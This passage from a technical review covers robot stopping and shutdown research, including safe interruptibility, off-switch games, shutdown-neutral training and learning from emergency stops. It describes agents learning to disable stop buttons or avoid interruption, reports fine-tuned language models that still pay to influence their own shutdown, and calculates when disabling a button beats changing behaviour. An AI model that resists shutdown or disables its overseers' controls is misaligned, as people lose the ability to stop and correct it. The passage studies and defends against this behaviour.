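| 0.5 | 13 of 14 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 of 14 | 1 |

Xiao and colleagues chose 0.5. When this judge replaced the simulator's stop, their trained policy's average success fell 4.7 points, from 79.6% to 74.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, their starting policy, lost 11.8 points by running to the limit. In the Object suite, however, the trained policy lost 8.2 points with the judge, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 0.4 by running to the limit. The judge may have lowered success there more than running to the limit would have, but we can't be sure because they did not run the trained policy to the limit without the judge.

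They also tested the trained policy on a real robot, in four tasks that involved putting toys away or clearing a table. Average success rose from 25% to 42.5%. That gain includes the effect of better movements as well as any benefit from better stopping, so it doesn't measure the judge's effect alone.

The harm from a wrong verdict also depends on what the system does next. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* found that a success detector remained useful for ending sub-tasks even when the researchers made it moderately inaccurate. In that system, a false report of success only returns control to a planner, which can repeat the instruction.

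### Moving when there is nothing to do

The lack of examples of holding still also affects what a robot does before a task begins. Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction in 200 simulated episodes each, all in the same kitchen with ten possible tasks. A policy counted as holding still if the gripper moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task. No policy held still in any episode. Five completed an unrequested task in 30.5–94% of episodes, depending on the policy. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but it moved its arm every time.

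The usual success rate doesn't show this because it counts only the task assigned to the episode. With an empty instruction, one GR00T policy completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of episodes, but it completed the assigned task in only 6.5%.

Instructions did affect which task the robot carried out. When two GR00T policies received the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. But they also moved in every episode when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Across six such instructions, they completed an unrequested task in 61% and 73% of episodes. Clearing the instruction after a robot finishes a task would therefore be an unreliable way to make it rest, since it might start another one.

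Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. With this added, no policy held still in any episode, and SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description.

The second remedy was a gate that, before the robot moves, compares the policy's action chunk for the actual instruction with its action chunk for an empty instruction. If the difference is no larger than the policy's normal random variation, the instruction apparently had no effect, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The range in the table covers an empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx".

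| Policy | Unrequested tasks completed, empty instruction | Held still with gate | Success on real instructions, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, official | 43.5% | 99–100% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 92.5% → 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 66–100% | 96.0% → 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 100% | 75.5% → 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 96–100% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
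| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 100% | 92.0% → 87.5% |

The gate may block a valid request for a task that the policy already does by default. Without an instruction, π0.5 usually puts the bowl on the plate. When a person asks for that, the chunks generated with and without the instruction can be nearly identical. The gate wrongly held π0.5 still on 22% of real instructions, mostly in three tasks, including the bowl task.

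Jang and colleagues tried the third remedy by retraining a GR00T policy after replacing 15% of the training instructions with empty, vague or random text and the matching movements with staying still. They repeated the training with three random seeds. None of the three policies completed a task in 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", and success on real instructions stayed above 90%. But small movements added up over 300 steps, so the policies did not always hold still. One held still in 87.5–100% of episodes, depending on the input, and another in only 1–57%.

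Retraining also failed when an instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. All three policies moved the robot every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but not to check whether the robot can carry out the task in the scene. Jang and colleagues used no real robot, so the gate is untested with noisy cameras and physical motors.

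In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested such false premises more widely by rewriting LIBERO instructions to contradict themselves, name missing objects, describe a false arrangement or require something physically impossible. Eight VLAs attempted these tasks in simulation, and the simulator checked whether they completed the original task anyway. π0.5 completed it in 77.2% of episodes, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. OpenVLA completed it in 22.5%, compared with 78.7% when the instruction was valid.

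OpenVLA's low figure doesn't mean that it refused. Hou and colleagues examined episodes in which a policy failed after a false instruction but had succeeded from the same starting state with a valid one. On average, the eight policies still moved 59–74% as far toward the original object as they had in the successful attempt. Their movements were only 13–37% weaker. Many had evidently tried the original task and failed, which Hou and colleagues call Failed Persistence.

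Hou and colleagues also cite the similarity of the first 20 movements, which averaged 65–85%, but this is weaker evidence. On their scale, 65% corresponds to paths about 4 centimetres apart. Two arms that start from the same position may stay that close for 20 steps even if they are heading for different objects, and the paper doesn't report the similarity in that case.

Asking the policies to check the premises first did not reliably help. With this request, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after false instructions, but its success on valid instructions fell more, by 38.8 points. The request had made it worse at following instructions in general.

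## Learning that is not distorted by interruption

A robot that cannot end its own episode needs people who can stop it. They can easily cut power to the motors, but if the robot is still learning, each interruption changes how much reward it collects, and it may learn to avoid interruptions or to bring them about.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. On the direct path, there is a 50% chance that a supervisor will halt the robot for the rest of the episode, so this path is worth 0.5 on average. On a longer path, the robot can first press a button that disables the halting, but its reward falls to 0.9. An ordinary reward-maximising robot takes the longer path. If the robot instead valued both paths as if nobody would ever halt it, the direct path would be worth 1 and the longer one 0.9, so it would not press the button.

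The robot can learn to press the button without understanding what it is for, as long as it presses it by chance during training and collects more reward afterwards. If step penalties make the expected reward from the remaining work negative, the robot can instead learn to get itself shut down, because this avoids further penalties, just as stopping does for an agent that quits its task.

Interruptions can distort learning even when a robot has no button to press. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Fetching boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

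### Interruption as an override

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in the world. It has three parts:

- an initiation function, written I, which indicates whether the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because a person has sent a stop signal
- an interruption policy, which chooses the agent's actions during the interruption, such as standing still
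- a probability θ that the agent obeys the signal

The agent's behaviour is then a mixture of the interruption policy and its own base policy:

behaviour = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × base policy

The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the base policy still becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions. It becomes optimal in this sense if the gap between its value and that of the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time. Both values are calculated from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. A weaker version of the definition requires only the gap's average over time to shrink to zero.

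The definition allows a loss of reward by design. In the delivery example, a safely interruptible robot keeps taking the direct path and earns 0.5 on average, although it could have earned 0.9. Orseau and Armstrong use a similar two-state example to prove that an agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions can fail to meet the definition.

### Why Q-learning ignores a forced action

Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in just the way that matters here. After each step, both move their estimate Q(s, a) of the value of action a in state s towards a target y, at a learning rate α:

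Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·y

| Method | Target y | Next action a′ in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it |
| Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent actually takes |

Suppose the delivery robot values stepping onto the supervised spot at 1. Once there, walking on is worth 1 and standing still until the end is worth 0. The robot steps onto the spot, and the override makes it stand still. With no discounting, Q-learning's target is 1, the value of walking on, so the estimate doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 0, the value of standing still, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.9. After many visits, with a halt on half of them, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5 and a robot using Sarsa switches to the detour, while Q-learning's estimate for the direct path stays at 1.

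Interruptions do not distort what Q-learning learns because it is off-policy, so it can learn the best policy while the agent follows another one. It treats a forced halt like any other action that the agent tried and need not repeat. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including actions that people force on it.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. When an interruption forces the next action, the target uses an action drawn from the base policy instead. They prove that Q-learning and this modified version, called Safe-Sarsa, both satisfy the stronger form of the definition.

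### What the proof requires

The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent's random exploration has to fade out, but the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. If the override always worked, the delivery robot might never try walking on, so the probability θ of obeying the override has to stay below 1 during learning.

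On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ, the probability that the agent obeys a stop signal, is 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still disregard about 7% of stop signals after a million steps. On another schedule, θ depends on the number of visits to a state, and the agent would disregard 1% of signals after 10,000 visits. Few people would accept either failure rate in a real robot's emergency stop. A smaller c lowers the rate but slows exploration in the places where people interrupt most. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. Once training is over, designers can make the robot obey every signal without distorting its learning.

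Orseau and Armstrong show that the weaker form of the definition can be satisfied even by an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to some writers' argument that a very intelligent agent would resist being switched off because a shutdown lowers its expected reward.

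They could not say whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. This gap is serious because developers use these policy-gradient methods to train many current robots and language models. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) cite it as a weakness of the approach. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown after training, just as a navigation agent can stop in the wrong place in an unfamiliar building.

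### When the environment does the interrupting

Q-learning also loses its protection if the interruption appears to the agent as a change in its environment. Suppose the supervisor lowers a gate instead of overriding the robot's action. The robot commands "forward" but remains stuck, and no other action would free it. The highest value available in this new state is 0, so Q-learning's target is also 0. The direct path now averages 0.5, so the Q-learning robot takes the detour, as the Sarsa robot did.

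How the programmer records the interruption can have the same effect. If the software stores the action the robot selected instead of the one the override imposed, Q-learning treats the halt as a possible result of walking forward and lowers that action's estimated value. Labelling the halt as a termination also lowers the estimate. Some designers do this on purpose to train robots from emergency stops, as the next section describes.

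Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, trained a Q-learning agent that learned to disable its off switch. In their grid world, the agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and occasionally pressed a button, which moved the agent away from its work in a random direction. The agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to work. It earned 9,945 points per trial, 22 fewer than the maximum possible without interruptions. An agent that was first exposed to the button after training never touched it and earned 5,655.

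To remedy this, they hid the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and motor commands switch to a simulation in which it keeps working, while a person steers the real body. The agent then earned the full 9,967 points by its own count, although its body spent 263 steps away from work or on the way back.

The agent must not notice the return to reality either. A copy of the agent first walks the body back to work before the original takes over. When Riedl and Harrison left out this step and slightly changed the layout and rewards, the agent disabled the button every time. Building a simulation that looks identical to a real warehouse through a robot's cameras would be much harder than building a second grid world.

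### The off-switch test in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour, includes the best-known early test of safe interruptibility. In the off-switch environment, an agent must pass through a narrow corridor to reach its goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends after 100 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the goal adds 50. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption.

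Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were standard at the time, each for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, went straight to the goal without using the button, as the theory predicted. But Rainbow did so only after the researchers changed their software to record the action the override imposed. They also made it learn from one step at a time, because the usual version sums rewards over several real steps and is therefore partly on-policy.

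Another environment in the set shows the drawback of learning this way. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, after which it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it would follow the best policy afterwards, which the whisky prevents. The same algorithm learned to avoid the flask when Sarsa's update rule replaced Q-learning's. An off-policy learner disregards all departures from its best policy, whether they come from a supervisor or from the agent's own unreliability.

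### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for driving too close but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam then becomes too afraid to brake, even on a snowy road, although his brakes still work.

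The original definition doesn't apply to this case, because each car's optimal policy depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set a condition on each learning step. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the distribution of the next estimate must not depend on how often any agent obeys interruptions. The agents must also keep exploring all states and actions.

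Q-learning meets this condition if every agent can see what all the others do and learns a value for each combination of actions, but not if each agent learns only about its own actions. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. When A chooses 0, their choices match 10% of the time. If interruptions also force B to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, they match only 1% of the time. A can't see the interruptions, so it learns that 0 is a worse choice.

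El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a group of agents can learn without distortion from interruptions by discarding every step in which any agent was interrupted, provided that all agents receive a signal when this happens. Deleting data can easily introduce a new bias. If people always interrupted a robot after it entered a certain room, deleting those steps would make the room seem unreachable. The proof avoids this by assuming that interruptions change only which action an agent takes, not what follows from it. Even then, interruptions may still influence which behaviour a group learns when it could settle into several stable patterns.

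### Shutdown as evidence

A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from an interruption. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2017, the robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as information.

Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to its planned action being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% probability to it being worth −1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits, and the owner lets good actions proceed and stops bad ones, the expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to let the owner decide whether to switch it off. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would not increase the expected value.

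The incentive also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, so the robot does better by waiting if the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time. For a robot that is 95% sure of its plan, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 0.95 − e, so an error rate above 5% makes it bypass the owner. As a robot learns and becomes more confident, it has less reason to accept correction, even if its confidence is misplaced.

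Thornley and colleagues object that the robot must already have the goal of satisfying its user, and that giving it this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, holds that much weaker concern is enough to prevent a catastrophe. A dog doesn't always do what its owner wants, but it may drop something from its mouth when told to. Similarly, an agent with some respect for human preferences could take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would end badly.

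Thorstad's point is plausible for an agent that understands requests and gives some weight to what people want. It doesn't help with the delivery robot, whose reward depends only on reaching the goal. That robot can learn nothing about its reward from a stop signal except that it is about to lose that reward.

### Agents without a preference for longer episodes

Elliott Thornley's proposal doesn't require the agent to care about human wishes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets the aim of creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult. Roughly, agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button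 is pressed, and more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether it is pressed.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Agents that respect human preferences would probably violate that assumption. Thornley instead drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

Thornley and colleagues want the agent to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Among episodes that end after ten steps, for example, it should prefer the one with the most reward. It should have no preference between a ten-step and a twenty-step episode, which they define behaviourally as choosing at random. They argue that, under some further conditions, such an agent will be neutral, meaning that it never gives up reward to make a longer or shorter episode more likely. In the delivery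 example, a full episode is worth 1 on the direct path and 0.9 on the detour. The detour's only advantage is that it makes a full episode more likely, so a neutral robot would not give up the extra reward to take it.

To train this behaviour, the agent plays a series of episodes in the same gridworld, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In the i-th episode of the series, a coin of value c earns

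reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short episode and the best long one earn the same at the start of a series. The first factor then makes the reward higher for whichever length has been rarer. If λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, then after a series opens with two long episodes, the best short episode earns 0.9⁻¹, or 1.11, and the best long one earns 0.9.

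The agent can't tell which episode of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and then collect as many coins as that length allows. In their experiments in nine small gridworlds, simple agents learned to do both, and learning to collect coins effectively didn't take many more episodes than with an ordinary reward.

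### Experiments with neural networks

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried the same reward on neural networks, using A2C and PPO, another policy-gradient method, for which safe interruptibility offers no guarantee. In gridworlds that were not in the training data, the agents scored 0.77 with A2C and 0.75 with PPO, on a scale where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often. They collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen. This score was 18% higher than that of ordinarily trained agents with A2C and 11% higher with PPO. The ordinarily trained agents did better in the training gridworlds, so the random choice of length may have kept the other agents from overfitting to them.

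The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts that described short and long episodes. They then gave the models a kind of choice that had not appeared in training, in which a model could accept a lower score for each episode length to make a later shutdown more likely. This trade always raised the expected score. For example, leaving the shutdown time alone might give equal chances of a short episode worth 2 and a long one worth 10, an average of 6. Accepting the trade might give a 10% chance of a short episode worth 1 and a 90% chance of a long one worth 9, an average of 8.2. A neutral model would refuse the trade.

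The table gives the results from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* before and after fine-tuning.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long episode | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% → 29.7% | 41.8% → 22.7% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0% |

The models learned the trained behaviour almost perfectly, but it carried over only in part. A neutral agent never pays, whereas these models still assigned a 23–30% probability to paying. Always picking the most likely answer would nearly eliminate the problem, but language models often sample their answers at random. An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller Llama model and prompts stating that the model could influence a human overseer. Training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

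Control prompts showed that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule. It favoured influencing shutdown when this also improved the score for each length, and had almost no preference when it did not change those scores. Llama became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so had no downside, so it may have learned to avoid a certain type of answer. All these prompts stated the probabilities and scores explicitly. A later section covers tests closer to real use, in which language models face a shutdown in the middle of a task.

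Even in theory, neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to continue its work, according to a reply posted with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The reply argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would sacrifice nothing to hide them, so people would probably notice them.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. In his example, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps were worth a hundred coins. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each episode only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would better match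 the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would have to prefer longer episodes.

The coin toss may matter less outside a gridworld. Thornley and colleagues point out that in the real world, nearly every action leads to a range of possible episode lengths, and a neutral agent chooses between such actions by how well they work out at each length. It would not toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. But it would still not sacrifice anything to run for longer, even though its owner sometimes wants it to. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral household robot has no reason to interrupt its cleaning to recharge.

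## Emergency stops as a training signal

Safe interruptibility keeps people's stop signals from influencing what an agent learns. But people usually press an emergency button because the robot is doing something wrong, and designers may want it to learn from the stop. In *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (2026), later revised as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa trained simulated agents whose only feedback was the stop. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa had already used emergency stops to speed up training, but their agents also received a reward for the task.

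Training starts from a prior policy, which is an existing but imperfect policy, for example one that imitates demonstrations. When the supervisor triggers a stop, the episode ends and the last action earns a reward of −1. All other actions earn 0. The supervisor is a program that knows an expert policy and its value estimates, Q*. It stops the agent when

Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a) > B

where a is the agent's action in state s, a* is the expert's action, and B is a threshold. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently, Pronovost and colleagues set B to 1, 3 or 5.

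A high threshold can let an agent waste time forever. Suppose the expert could still earn a return of 200 from the lander's position, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the lander hovers for one step and is otherwise no worse off, the achievable return falls by 2, to 198. A supervisor with a threshold of B = 1 stops the lander, but one with B = 3 or 5 does not, however often the lander repeats the step.

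### Many policies avoid every stop

Avoiding stops narrows the set of acceptable policies, but seldom to one. If φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop after action a in state s, an agent that only avoids stops maximises

J = −E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

The maximum of J is 0, and every policy that never triggers a stop reaches it. The expert's policy is normally one of these, but policies that hover or fly in circles may be too, and the penalty cannot be used to rank them.

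In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed training on this penalty alone, assuming that the timing of interventions shows where the policy is going wrong. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also subtracts ω·D at each step. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the prior policy. With ω = 0, RIFT has the same objective as RLIF.

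Suppose a lander chooses once among three manoeuvres. The prior policy picks a dangerous descent 50% of the time, a safe descent 45% and hovering 5%, and the supervisor always stops the dangerous descent and nothing else. Under RLIF, any mixture of safe descents and hovering is optimal. Under RIFT, the best probability for each manoeuvre is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a)/ω)

where π₀(a) is its probability under the prior policy. With ω = 0.1, the dangerous descent almost disappears, while the safe descent rises to 90% and hovering to 10%. But if the prior policy had hovered more often than it descended safely, RIFT would have favoured hovering.

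Avoiding stops can also make a policy worse. Pronovost and colleagues show that a small update away from stops brings the agent closer to the expert, to a first approximation, if

Σ φ(s, a) × [μ_agent(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)] > 0

where μ is the discounted share of time spent in a state and taking an action there. Stops therefore have to occur mainly where the agent goes more often than the expert would. If a supervisor always stops a robot beside a wall, where it spends 30% of its time and the expert spends 5%, the sum is 0.25. If a nervous supervisor always stops it near its goal, where it spends 10% of its time and the expert spends 40%, the sum is −0.30, and the robot learns to stay away from its goal.

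### Landing or staying in the air

In one set of experiments, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the threshold with simple rules. They plotted the expert's positions and speeds, then stopped the agent when it entered a range the expert never used, for example by moving at an unusual vertical speed. Agents trained with either method learned to avoid stops. The RLIF agents did so by staying away from the ground, and their behaviour varied widely between training runs. The RIFT agents learned to land, although they sometimes crashed under rules that covered only horizontal motion.

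RIFT also learned to land when the vertical-speed rule would have stopped the expert. It descended more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

With the threshold supervisor, RIFT succeeded more often than RLIF across the tested thresholds. Its advantage was greatest when B was high and the stops were least informative. The test's design partly explains this pattern, because Pronovost and colleagues chose the three values of B based on how well RLIF performed with them.

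The same pattern appeared on two other simulated bodies. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, RIFT earned more reward than either RLIF or the prior policy at thresholds of 5 and 10. The best ω was 0.001 at a threshold of 5 and 0.01 at a threshold of 10. On Bipedal Walker, RIFT did best with ω at 0.01 but still performed well at values up to 100 times higher.

Pronovost and colleagues also added mistakes to the supervisor's decisions. The table gives success rates.

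| Supervisor's mistakes | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Overlooks 80% of bad actions | 31% | 99% |
| Overlooks 99% of bad actions | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of good episodes | 47% | 92% |
| Stops 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

Overlooking 99% of bad actions has the same average effect as cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.01, and RIFT could still learn from a penalty that small. An unnecessary stop does more damage because it also ends the episode, so the agent never observes what would have followed.

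RIFT depends on the prior policy having useful information that the stops lack. When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior policy that had learned only from the stop penalty, RIFT did no better than RLIF, although this prior policy already succeeded about half the time. Staying close to a random prior policy made the results worse.

### How a label can act as a penalty

An emergency stop ends the episode, so it can be recorded as a termination. Pronovost and colleagues tested this label with the penalty set to zero. The agent learned to avoid stops, and its success rate in Lunar Lander collapsed, even though it had no reward to learn from and should have kept its prior policy.

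The cause lies in V(s′), the estimated value of the state where the stop occurred, which truncation counts in the learning target and termination leaves out. V(s′) need not be zero when the penalty is, because the learning algorithm adds terms of its own. For example, it rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions somewhat random. Suppose these terms average 0.05 per step, which makes continuing forever worth 5 at a discount factor of 0.99. The targets with no penalty are then:

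| Label for the stop | Target after an ordinary step | Target after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 4.95 | 0 |
| Truncation | 4.95 | 4.95 |

Labeling an emergency stop as termination lowers the target by 4.95, nearly five times the intended penalty of 1. If the stop is labeled as truncation instead, it has the same target as an ordinary step before the penalty, and the penalty lowers that target by exactly 1.

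The label can also have the opposite effect. If the extra terms averaged −0.05, a termination would raise the target from −4.95 to 0 and encourage the agent to get itself stopped, as in quitting.

In the ideal version of RIFT, the reward for randomness and the penalty for leaving the prior policy cancel as long as the agent follows that policy. With no stop penalty, the label would make no difference. But Pronovost and colleagues' software approximates the prior policy and adjusts the reward for randomness automatically, so the two terms may not cancel. This probably explains why the policy changed at all.

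Truncation has a weakness too. If the supervisor ends every episode that reaches a certain state s′, the agent never acts from there, so V(s′) is little more than a guess based on similar states.

Whether a designer should accept that weakness depends on whether the robot could have continued. *ReBound* (2026), a study of agile driving, describes the common practice of treating collisions as terminations. That is reasonable if a crash would end the drive, but after an emergency stop the robot could often have gone on to complete its task.

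### How people intervene

Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated expert instead of human supervisors, and people seem to follow a different rule when they intervene. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The quality of the arm's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to take over when the arm had made no progress for a while or had lost some.

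Such a supervisor would probably stop a hovering lander even though each step is only slightly worse than the best one. Human stops may therefore rule out some of the useless policies that a high threshold allows. But they also come later, so the penalty falls on an action well after the original mistake. If the delay is ten steps, learning can carry the penalty back to the mistake at 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its strength. It also penalizes the actions in between, including any sensible attempts to recover.

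*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, spreads the penalty over several steps before each intervention, with the largest share on the last step. It penalises only the first few interventions in an episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward.

The timing of interventions matters a lot for RLIF. In Luo and colleagues' test with a simulated hand that had to turn a pen, agents scored 78 on average when the supervisor intervened after bad actions, but 35 when it intervened at random. The difference was smaller for the simulated Hopper, with scores of 109 and 91 respectively. Because random interventions don't show which actions are bad, much of the Hopper's success must have come from something else, such as the starting data or the supervisor's own movements after taking over.

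When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. Their method did better by giving a bonus for the person's corrective movements instead of penalising the actions that came before them. It can't learn this way from an emergency stop alone, because the stop includes no correction.

### Evidence from real robots

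Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only in simulation. They trained the lander for 2.5 million steps, which a person would need about 69 hours to watch at ten steps per second. Other methods have learned much faster from interventions on real robots.

The closest real-world case is *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), which trained a wheeled robot to drive on pavements. A person walking nearby switched off the robot's autonomy when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, then steered it back. The robot learned from 17.4 kilometres of driving with 1,926 such interventions, or about one every 9 metres. A network predicted from the camera image which steering commands would lead to an intervention, and the robot chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk.

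On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between interventions. A policy that imitated the good driving in the same data averaged 13.4 metres. Another reinforcement learning method, trained with a reward of −1 for each intervention, averaged only 2.0 metres, so the choice of algorithm mattered as well as the signal. After the robot trained on a further 1.3 kilometres, its average on that stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. These averages are based on only about 13 and 6 interventions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

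Kahn and colleagues labelled interventions in almost the opposite way from truncation. In training, they assumed that the robot would stay switched off whatever it did next, and their planner added up the predicted risk over all future steps. In a ten-step plan, an intervention predicted with certainty at step 3 therefore adds 8 to the total risk, compared with 2 for one at step 9. This gives the robot a strong reason to delay interventions, but it couldn't avoid them by standing still because it could choose only its direction, whereas the lander could stay in the air.

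Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes in total. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds. But the supervisor could take over and steer the arm, so these results don't show that stops alone would have been enough.

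Corrections aren't always better than stops, though. *ROVE* (2026), a study of real humanoid robots, warns that people's corrections are often hesitant or wrong, and that a robot trained to copy them can learn the same faults.

### Avoiding the behaviour or avoiding the stop

A robot can avoid stops by giving up the behaviour that prompts them or by making it harder for people to stop it, and either way it avoids the same penalty. In Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, the agent had no way to disable or evade the supervisor, so the experiments can't show which it would have learned if both had been possible.

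Staying close to the prior policy helps, but a robot can still do better by disabling its supervisor's stop button. Suppose a delivery robot gets stopped whenever it takes a corner too fast. Its prior policy slows down at 20% of corners and disables the button 1% of the times it passes it. With RIFT and ω = 0.1, always slowing down adds a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/0.2), or 0.16, at each corner for departing from the prior policy. Disabling the button adds a one-time penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/0.01), or 0.46. Ignoring discounting, a robot with three or more corners ahead therefore gets a smaller total penalty by disabling the button than by slowing down at every corner.

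A safely interruptible robot would have no reason to disable the stop button, but it would also learn nothing from being stopped at corners. Designers who want a robot to learn from stops therefore need to keep the button out of its reach or penalise tampering separately.

Supervisors also stop robots for reasons unrelated to the robots' behaviour, and penalising those stops would teach the wrong lesson. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a training episode on a real car ended whenever the safety driver intervened. If the intervention had nothing to do with bad driving, an "undo" command discarded the episode and restored the model to its earlier state.

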